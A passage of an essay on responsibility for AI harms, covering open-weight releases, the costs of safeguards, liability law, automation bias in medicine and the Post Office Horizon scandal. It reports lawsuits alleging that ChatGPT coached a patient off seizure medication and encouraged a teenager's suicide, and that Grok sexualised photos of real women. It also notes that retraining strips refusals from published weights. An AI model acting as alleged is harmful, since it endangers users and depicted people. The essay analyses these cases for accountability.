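Publishing a model's weights permanently adds to what people can do, because the developer cannot take back the copies. Until recently, automated break-ins required the strongest models, which were available only as hosted services, but small models that people can run themselves are becoming competitive. A developer can argue that its weights add little because similar ones are already public, and this may be true of each release compared with the last even when ten releases together add a great deal. Like the trawler crews in Morrow's example, each developer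 may act reasonably by its own standards and still contribute to a bad result. Each should therefore also compare its model with what people could do before the series of releases began.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

A refusal that stops a wrongdoer may also stop someone with a good reason for asking. FIRE warns that developers who face broad liability will make their systems refuse to discuss whole subjects, including everyday ones such as which chemicals to clean a bathroom with. It cites the case of two mushroom enthusiasts who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. They sued the publisher and lost. The court feared that such liability would discourage people from writing about any activity that could lead to injury, including beekeeping.

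Those readers used the book properly, but it was wrong, so the case is closer to a malfunction than to misuse. The court's worry about useful information still applies, though, and FIRE adds that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot check each sentence before publishing it and so has to rely on blunt filters. FIRE is right about this drawback, but its size varies a great deal with the kind of misuse.

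Restricting tools does serious harm in computer security, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. The rule also hindered researchers who wanted to report security flaws across borders. After they and the software companies protested, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* derives a demanding standard from the principle of doing no harm: a developer should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier for attackers significantly more than it helps defenders. It also notes that requiring a person to approve each step does nothing against deliberate attacks, since the attacker can approve them. Such a safeguard would mostly burden honest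 users.

Refusing to make sexualised images of identifiable people restricts legitimate users very little. A developer or legislature that drew the line carelessly could still block legitimate uses. A filter against all nudity, for example, would block medical images. Minnesota has banned AI products that create sexual images from real people's pictures, and xAI is challenging the ban as a violation of free speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for the company, agrees that the law has real problems because it is not narrowly tailored. That objection applies to how Minnesota drew the line and does not justify xAI in leaving the images unblocked.

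The same point arises in a lawsuit over medical advice, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents of a 31-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, and that she died as a result. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules forbid its models from reproducing copyrighted text, even if the user asks for it, but are less strict about medical guidance. They conclude that the company knew how to build the safeguard she needed. OpenAI says she used a model it has since withdrawn. It had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit.

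The comparison with copyright shows that a strict rule was possible, but not how much harm it would have done. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a ban on all advice about medicines would leave many of them worse informed. A narrower rule against planning withdrawal from seizure medication without a doctor would do those users almost no harm. If the allegations are true, OpenAI owed her that narrower rule.

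A host can reduce the burden further by treating users differently. It might let a verified security firm test for flaws while refusing the same request from an anonymous account. A developer that publishes weights has to choose one setting for everyone. People who know how to retrain the model can remove its refusals, so the refusals may mainly inconvenience honest users who lack that skill. They still stop casual misuse, which matters when someone can request something harmful in a single sentence.

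### How much control the supplier kept

A supplier that can still stop misuse of its product has duties that continue after the sale. In January 2026, X, the social network on which Grok runs, announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A company that hosts a model can make a change like this for all its users at once. If xAI, Grok's developer, had published the image model's weights, copies already downloaded would have kept working as before.

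Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that state-of-the-art safeguards must be in place when the user gains access to the model. For a model that people download, that is the time of the download. Users of a hosted service gain access anew with every request, so the host has to keep its safeguards up to date. A host can also learn of misuse, and may then have a duty to report offenders or block their access. A host that unknowingly stores illegal images is not criminally liable for storing them, but it must remove or block them without delay once it finds out.

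A developer does not escape these duties by giving up control of a model, because it decides to do so while it still has control. If it publishes the weights, it has to do its testing beforehand. If serious misuse is likely and only continuing supervision could prevent it, the developer should not publish them.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise suppliers to prefer hosting for this reason, but they don't consider ethics. Publishing a model also has moral advantages, because researchers can examine it and a letting agency could run it without sending its applicants' data to another company. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* does not resolve the tension between restricted access, which some approaches to ethical design favour, and the openness traditional in security research. The case for publishing is strongest where the model adds little to what wrongdoers can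 already do.

Control can also pass to a third party. If that party retrains a model to produce illegal images, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think criminal liability shifts mainly to it. The moral position is similar, but the original developer can still bear some responsibility. If the developer knew when it published the model that a trivial change would remove the refusals, it foresaw that someone would make that change.

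### Whether a model can see the context

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. This is a general reason to limit what we expect from developers. For example, a bank and a fraudster might both request a friendly email urging customers to update their details. The text may be the same in both cases, but it becomes phishing when the fraudster adds a link to a fake website. A model that accepts such requests will sometimes help a fraudster, but one that refused them all would be useless for marketing.

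Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They think the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in email filters that can examine the link and the sender. This makes sense for phishing, where such filters already exist. It also explains why the ranking program cannot always detect discrimination. A request to prefer applicants who can move in soon may reflect an empty flat or a prejudice against people who must give long notice.

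But the argument is weak where the output itself reveals the wrong. A request to undress a woman in a photograph may omit whether she consents, but a model can refuse until someone shows that she does, without knowing the user's plans. The conversation may also provide context. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges either that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages or that OpenAI had never designed it to do so. A threat is easier to recognise after a crime than before it, so a court should ask what the messages showed at the time. Still, a developer cannot use Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to excuse ignoring context that its system had.

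The argument also concerns models, but a host operates more than a model and can notice that one account has requested four thousand friendly emails in the names of thirty different banks. A developer that publishes weights can more fairly say that it cannot judge individual requests, but it has also given up the chance to notice such patterns. It must rely on other people's defences, so it should find out whether they exist before publishing.

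In his 2016 paper *Faultless Responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi starts instead from good or bad outcomes that arise from many people's actions, none of which need be good or bad by itself. He proposes finding the network of agents who brought about the outcome and treating each of them as fully responsible by default. An agent can escape this responsibility only by showing that it should not count as part of the cause. The aim is to give everyone in the network a reason to change what they do until the outcome improves. Floridi separates this kind of responsibility from blame and punishment, which would require looking at each agent's intentions.

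If a family comes near the bottom of every list because most agencies in town use the same program, then on Floridi's view the developer, the agencies and their managers must all help to put this right, even if nobody intended the result. This is an advantage over holding people responsible only when one guilty person can be found. But treating everyone as fully responsible ignores large differences between them. For example, the company that supplies an agency's electricity also contributed, but it can only affect the ranking by cutting off the power.

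Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps to correct this by directing attention to whoever can act effectively. Under Floridi's proposal, a developer cannot conclude that phishing is solely the email companies' problem. A developer that cannot recognise a fraudulent request may still be able to close accounts after complaints and warn the email companies about new kinds of fraud. Shared responsibility is therefore a reasonable default, as long as each party's duties vary with its foresight, its contribution, its control and the burden of acting. A developer with few ways to act owes little, but it has to show that its options are limited.

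### The defence that the user did it

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied this, saying that any harm was due wholly or partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times, which cites NBC News. The newspaper's survey of lawsuits against OpenAI mentions no verdict in the case.

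These are different claims. "Unauthorized" means the use broke the company's terms, and a company rarely forbids something it has not foreseen. "Unintended" relies on the intended-purpose rule. "Unforeseeable" would be a real excuse if true, but it is hard to believe that a company with hundreds of millions of users could not foresee that some of them would be suicidal teenagers. The company also says in its reply that the user may have caused only part of the harm, which leaves open the possibility that the developer contributed the rest.

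"Misuse" is also an odd word for what Raine did, because a boy in a suicidal crisis may be unable to judge what is unsafe. Safeguards against encouraging suicide exist to protect people in this state. If a child opens a medicine bottle with a faulty child-proof cap, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying children were not supposed to open the bottle. OpenAI may still have a good defence if its safeguards were reasonable and worked as well as anyone could expect, but that defence would depend on OpenAI's conduct rather than Raine's.

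The defence fits better when an adult sets out to harm someone else. In another suit that Hindustan Times describes, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. If his allegation is true, she is to blame, but OpenAI may be too. He would have to show that the company could have foreseen and prevented such help at a reasonable cost.

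Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued only xAI, the developer of Grok. Her complaint alleges that Grok altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that the complaint neither names nor identifies those users. Most of her claims are typical of a suit over a dangerous product, such as defective design and failure to warn, but she also alleges intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of her privacy rights. The users could still be at fault even though she did not sue them. They may be hard to find, and only xAI could change what Grok does.

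xAI also did more than a shop that sells a camera. Grok ran on xAI's own computers and produced each picture on request. This makes xAI more like a print shop that prints whatever customers bring in than like the manufacturer of a printing press. A print shop that installed a machine to fill every order unseen would still have to answer for how it had set up the machine. A developer that only publishes weights is closer to the manufacturer, because the user makes the image on her own equipment.

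So far, much of the dispute between St. Clair and xAI has been about which court should hear it. St. Clair sued in New York. xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming that the terms of service she had signed required her to bring the case there (Brewer, 2026, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). On 20 October 2026, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). A judge in California had already declined, on 28 September, to pause a proposed class action by other women or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Neither judge was deciding whether xAI is responsible for the images. St. Clair's user agreement with xAI may determine which court hears her case, but it doesn't cover what xAI owed her as the person in the pictures.

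Some legislators want to settle the question by statute. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI developers and make deployers liable if they misuse a system and harm someone. Minnesota's ban on AI nudification is already in force. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and victims can claim damages. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's challenge continues, partly because the company had waited three months to sue.

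### American copyright law and the suppliers of tools

The best-known American rulings on when the supplier of a tool is liable for what its customers do with it come from copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of a video recorder because people used it to copy films. The Supreme Court held that selling a device does not make the seller liable if the device has substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), companies had distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses, but the Court held that a supplier is liable if it actively encourages people to infringe copyright.

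The Court returned to the question in *Cox v. Sony*. A monitoring company had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to illegal copying. Cox warned and suspended some customers but kept serving others, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). An appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement, because it had supplied a service knowing that people would use it to infringe.

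On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed this decision and returned the case to the lower courts. It held that a supplier is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the supplier either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* explains that a "tailored" service is one with no substantial lawful use.

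All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not accept the new test. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability". She thought it was enough to say that the facts did not show Cox had the necessary intent.

Sotomayor's approach fits the ethics better than the majority's. Cox could foresee the infringement and had the power to cut people off. But cutting off a household punishes everyone in it for what one person downloaded, and an internet connection gives no special help with copying music. These are good reasons to excuse Cox, but they would not excuse every supplier that knows about misuse. The majority's test would treat Cox the same as a supplier that could have prevented serious harm with a cheap filter.

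A nudifying app would be a tailored service in the Court's sense, but a general-purpose model has so many lawful uses that its developer would be liable only for encouraging wrongdoing. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts that the ruling will have profound consequences for generative AI companies. But the ruling concerns copyright, so it does not decide claims like St. Clair's, which rest on product liability, negligence and privacy.

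Even within copyright, a narrow test for suppliers can leave nobody liable. In *Operational Agency*, written shortly before the ruling, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, so it is hard to show that she intended the copying. The developer can cite *Sony* and argue that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts should examine how the system works, including its safety features, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. However, carelessness is not part of the test in *Cox*.

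### German criminal law and the European ban

German criminal law also requires intent, but a supplier can have it without wanting the crime to happen. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues asked two public prosecutors and two legal scholars to assess scenarios in which someone uses an AI model to make child sexual abuse material. They concluded that the user is the main offender and that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German law does not hold companies criminally liable, so the accused would be an individual, such as a company's legal representative or an independent developer.

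If a supplier's safeguards meet the current state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed. Missing or outdated safeguards may show that the supplier consciously accepted the risk. Under *Cox*, by contrast, knowing about a risk and doing little would not be enough for liability. The two standards differ partly because illegal copies of songs do far less harm than images of child abuse. The conclusions about aiding are legal opinions on invented scenarios, so German courts may draw the line elsewhere.

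The European Union has made safeguards a duty in their own right. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the AI Act's bans to systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers had pushed for the ban since the controversy over Grok, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

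The regulation bars developers, which the Act calls providers, from supplying a system intended to produce such material. It also bars them from supplying one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The measures must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, at least those that need no significant technical modification. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. Developers may still build models that can make such images, since the duty begins when they put a system on the market or into service.

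This second case replaces the intended-purpose rule with a test close to the first, third and fourth factors: whether the output was foreseeable, whether the safeguards were reasonable for that system, and what the developer could still do. A host may have to monitor for misuse and act on reports, while a developer that released a model openly has to take only the corrective steps that such a release allows. The regulation does not take into account how much the system added to what the user could already do. That is defensible for these images, because each one wrongs the person it depicts, even if the user could have made it with another program.

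Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Accidental output does not count, and a deployer may use a system with poor safeguards for lawful work. The Act does not count people who use AI for purely private purposes as deployers, so they are mainly subject to national criminal law. A company that deliberately exploits a missing safeguard violates the ban, as does the developer that failed to provide it, and neither can use the other's fault as an excuse.

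## How well people supervise AI in practice

Even when a developer has built reasonable safeguards, some mistakes will reach the person who is supposed to catch them. The branch manager at the letting agency is to blame for passing on a bad ranking only if she could have noticed the problem and done something about it. Most of the useful evidence on whether people can do this comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer and see whether doctors spot it.

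A supervisor may trust the machine over her own judgement, stop paying attention, lose the skill she needs, or stop feeling that the result is hers. These failures have different causes, so a manager who is suspicious of the machine may still be too tired to pay attention, or may be alert but never have learned to judge a reference.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions containing clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. According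 to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the mistakes did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it didn't measure how much the course helped, but doctors who had taken it were still susceptible to automation bias.

Doctors can make mistakes even when they check an AI's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions with and without a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The researchers then looked at the questions on which doctor and model disagreed, and at whether the cited sources seemed to support the model's answer.

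| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctors resisted the model's incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

A careful supervisor ought to look at the sources, yet doing so left these doctors much more open to wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from the doctors' prior leanings and not from the citations, because they judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and someone already inclined to agree may see support more readily. The doctors still gained overall, presumably because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

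Explanations do not reliably prevent wrong AI advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in a wrong answer. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

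The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes in detail the best-known older experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

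These figures probably overstate what happens in a hospital, where a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon be dropped. The radiologists also never worked without suggestions, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. But if experienced radiologists get more than half of their answers wrong under certain conditions, it is harder to blame one of them for failing to do better than to blame whoever created the conditions, provided that person could have known about the effect.

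### Doctors who ignore good advice

A supervisor can also fail by overruling a model that is right. When the doctors in the citation study saw no source supporting the model's recommendations, they rejected about two thirds of the correct ones.

This may help to explain why doctors in one study mostly failed to benefit from a language model that could give them better answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Half of the doctors could use a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

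Later trials are more encouraging about whether AI helps doctors, but they do not clearly show that doctors improve on what the AI can do alone. *AI Consilium* reports that GPT-4 improved doctors' scores in a trial on managing patients' care, although they took longer, and that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but again they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

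These trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. A doctor in a clinic does that work herself and may notice that the patient is afraid of something he hasn't mentioned. Unlike the model, she can also owe him an explanation. These are reasons to keep the doctor involved, but the trials still count against a common defence of human oversight. An organisation cannot assume that adding a person to an accurate system makes its decisions more accurate.

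### Where checking worked

Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). They examined lung tissue both with and without help from an AI model, which showed when the model had changed a diagnosis for the worse. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Its help improved the pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it. They were less accurate with the model's help in 32 observations, and they had adopted its mistake in only 12 of these.

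So the pathologists adopted a harmful error in about a tenth of the cases where the model was wrong, whereas wrong suggestions misled even Dratsch's most experienced readers more than half the time. The two trials differed in several ways. The lung model was real and was wrong about 2% of the time, and its mistakes arose naturally, while Dratsch's team made up the suggestions, including the wrong ones. Some natural mistakes may be easy to recognise, and others may concern tissue that the pathologist would have misjudged even without the model. The lung trial also appeared in the paper that presents the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

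The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation. How hard the evidence is to check may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong output more often.

The letting agency's manager is badly placed in both respects. To verify that an applicant belongs in fortieth place, she would have to read and compare all sixty forms, which is the work the program was supposed to save. But she could easily check a single fact, such as whether the arrears on an applicant's record are his. She might therefore be to blame for missing a surname mix-up but not a slight skew in the ranking.

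### Attention over time

People also miss errors because they stop looking closely. Baum and colleagues call monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after the wartime air force had worried about radar operators missing signals. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. Their performance had already declined after the first half hour. The task required no expertise, and there was no machine to defer to.

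Trust can make people worse at supervising AI. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over. Most accepted that they were responsible when using such a car, so people can evidently accept responsibility in general and still not watch the road.

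A more reliable system may be harder to supervise because its mistakes are rarer. If the ranking program made one serious mistake in every thousand applications, a manager who checked sixty each working day would meet one about every three weeks. The rest of the time, she would get the same result whether she checked carefully or not at all. Little would remind her that the checks mattered, and her colleagues might reasonably wonder why she was so slow.

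Whether a supervisor is to blame for a lapse in attention can depend on what she could have done earlier. When the manager overlooks the error, she may be unable to concentrate any better. But if she knew an hour earlier that she was tired and could have stopped, she is like the driver who knows he has epilepsy. If the agency requires her to check without a break, she could not have stopped, and the agency is more to blame than she is.

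### Loss of skill

Even an alert and sceptical supervisor has to be able to recognise a mistake. The main evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting these growths.

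The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after its introduction. Scimex reports that 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

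Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result surprised him. He suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. The study cannot prove this, because it had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months. The doctors may have been busier in the second period, or their patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The study also measured how well doctors perform without AI, not how well they notice what an AI system has missed. But a doctor who overlooks more growths by herself will probably also overlook more of those the system misses.

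Patients seem to benefit while the AI is running. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection was 12.5% higher overall with AI and that doctors did not remove more harmless tissue. A hospital could therefore decide that some loss of skill is acceptable. That decision would be easier to defend if the AI were always available and doctors had no duty to correct it. But a hospital that makes doctors responsible for catching the AI's errors is relying on the skill that the AI may be weakening.

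Ignorance of this danger was a good excuse in 2021, when even the researchers did not expect the result, but it is a weaker one now. Someone who lost a skill through years of doing what her employer asked is also less to blame than someone who let it lapse through laziness, although the harm to patients is the same.

### An overseer with one option

The remaining mechanism is that the person who presses the button may no longer feel that she caused the result if a machine has narrowed down the choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated delivery drone in *Don't blame me*.

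The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone in flight. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound alerted the participant. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They were assigned to four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, what looked like an AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

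In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among those still available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, even those that looked plausible, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience a bad outcome. For the groups with restricted choices, this meant the supposedly safe options were wrong. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

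People with only one option felt significantly less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

Participants whose choices were restricted did not hold the developer any more responsible. According to the paper's abstract, their judgements about the AI did not change either, although the detailed results show a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Overall, participants felt less responsible themselves without clearly holding the AI or the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues also observe that participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and conclude that people treated the AI as a moral agent. That conclusion may go too far, because someone who agrees that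 "the system was responsible for the crash" may mean only that the system caused it, as one might say that ice was responsible for a fall.

The final video also shows why feeling responsible differs from being responsible. Nobody in any group could have saved the drone. People with six options felt more responsible because they mistakenly thought another choice might have worked. People with one option saw their situation more accurately. If their weaker sense of responsibility is a problem, it is because they had been left without control, and persuading them to feel worse about the crash would not restore it.

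In the first nine videos, though, people with one option made better and faster decisions than everyone else. This is unsurprising, since the only action available to them was the right one. Reducing six options to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. The arrangement that made the drone safer in this experiment therefore also left people with little to decide. They could reject the one action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in such cases.

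The participants were novices watching a simulation, and one crash at the end of a short session is mild compared with a real accident. The study also does not show that people who feel less responsible supervise less well. In the driving study, people's sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control. A weak sense of authorship may still do damage in other ways, which neither experiment tested. For instance, a manager who regards the refusals as the program's decisions may not think it is her job to explain them.

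### The Post Office and Horizon

The history of the British Post Office is strong evidence that people have these difficulties even when they supervise ordinary software that takes no initiative, and not only with sophisticated machines.

In 1999 the Post Office began to roll out Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, to its branches. Horizon recorded transactions and worked out how much money a branch should have, but defects in the system made it appear that money was missing. The Post Office trusted the software's figures and accused the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to Lloyd's Press Association report *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, and others lost all their money or were shunned by their neighbours.

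The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human consequences and compensation, in July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports the inquiry's findings that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that senior people at the Post Office maintained that the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty.

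Horizon had almost no operational autonomy and pursued no goals, yet the subpostmasters had little power to direct, check or stop it. They could count the cash in the till and see that the total on the screen made no sense, but they could not look inside the software to find out why. The Post Office and Fujitsu could investigate and correct the fault, but they did not believe the subpostmasters who had noticed it. The Post Office instead treated the shortfalls as evidence against the subpostmasters.

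The number of cases was another warning. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about seven times as many each year. The Post Office could have asked why so many people it had trusted with its branches suddenly seemed to be stealing. But the increase could also have meant that a better accounting system was catching more thieves. The figures alone couldn't show whether the software was at fault, so someone needed to test it independently of the accusations.

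At least at first, this was institutional automation bias, but the Post Office's later conduct was worse than bias. It spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. An organisation that has accused hundreds of people has a reason not to find out that it was wrong. Like the negotiator who never opens the page of reasons, the Post Office cannot use ignorance as an excuse, because it worked to stay ignorant.

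### The presumption that computers work

A change in English criminal law made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in court to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

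In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section without replacing it. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000, the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

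Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to a computer system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to challenge the presumption that it worked correctly, even though the defence need only raise a doubt. A subpostmaster could say that she had taken nothing and that the total must be wrong, but to show that Horizon might have been at fault, she needed information that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The presumption therefore favoured the side that already knew more about the software.

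There is a case for presuming that a computer was working correctly. Prosecutors use computer records in many trials, including large numbers of routine driving cases, and the courts would slow down if an expert had to vouch for the machine each time. The presumption makes sense where a device is simple, many people have tested it and mistakes soon come to light. Horizon met none of these conditions for the subpostmasters.

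It is also uncertain whether the old rule would have saved them, because the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and might have found a witness to say so in court. But section 69 would have required the Post Office to prove this, and the defence could have questioned the witness about known faults. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament repealed a similar rule for civil cases in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. People accused of crimes therefore face a presumption that the computer was working properly, while parties to civil cases do not.

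### The state of reform and of the inquiry

The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024, but the presumption that helped to produce them remains in force. Between January and April 2025, the government invited views on whether it was still fit for purpose. The government suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The last example is debatable, since a breathalyser also calculates its result, and a driver who thinks the reading is wrong cannot inspect the calculation either.

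By September 2026 the government had not published its promised summary of the responses. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported early in 2026 that the minister Lord Stockwood had said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". On 10 March the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill concerning computer evidence. One peer was willing to give the government the benefit of the doubt but complained that the outcome left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

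The inquiry has also taken longer than its chairman hoped. On 8 July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing five more volumes, which will be published together and cover the whole history of Horizon. Before publishing them, he must warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. In mid-November 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still had only the first volume. The police are waiting for the rest before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

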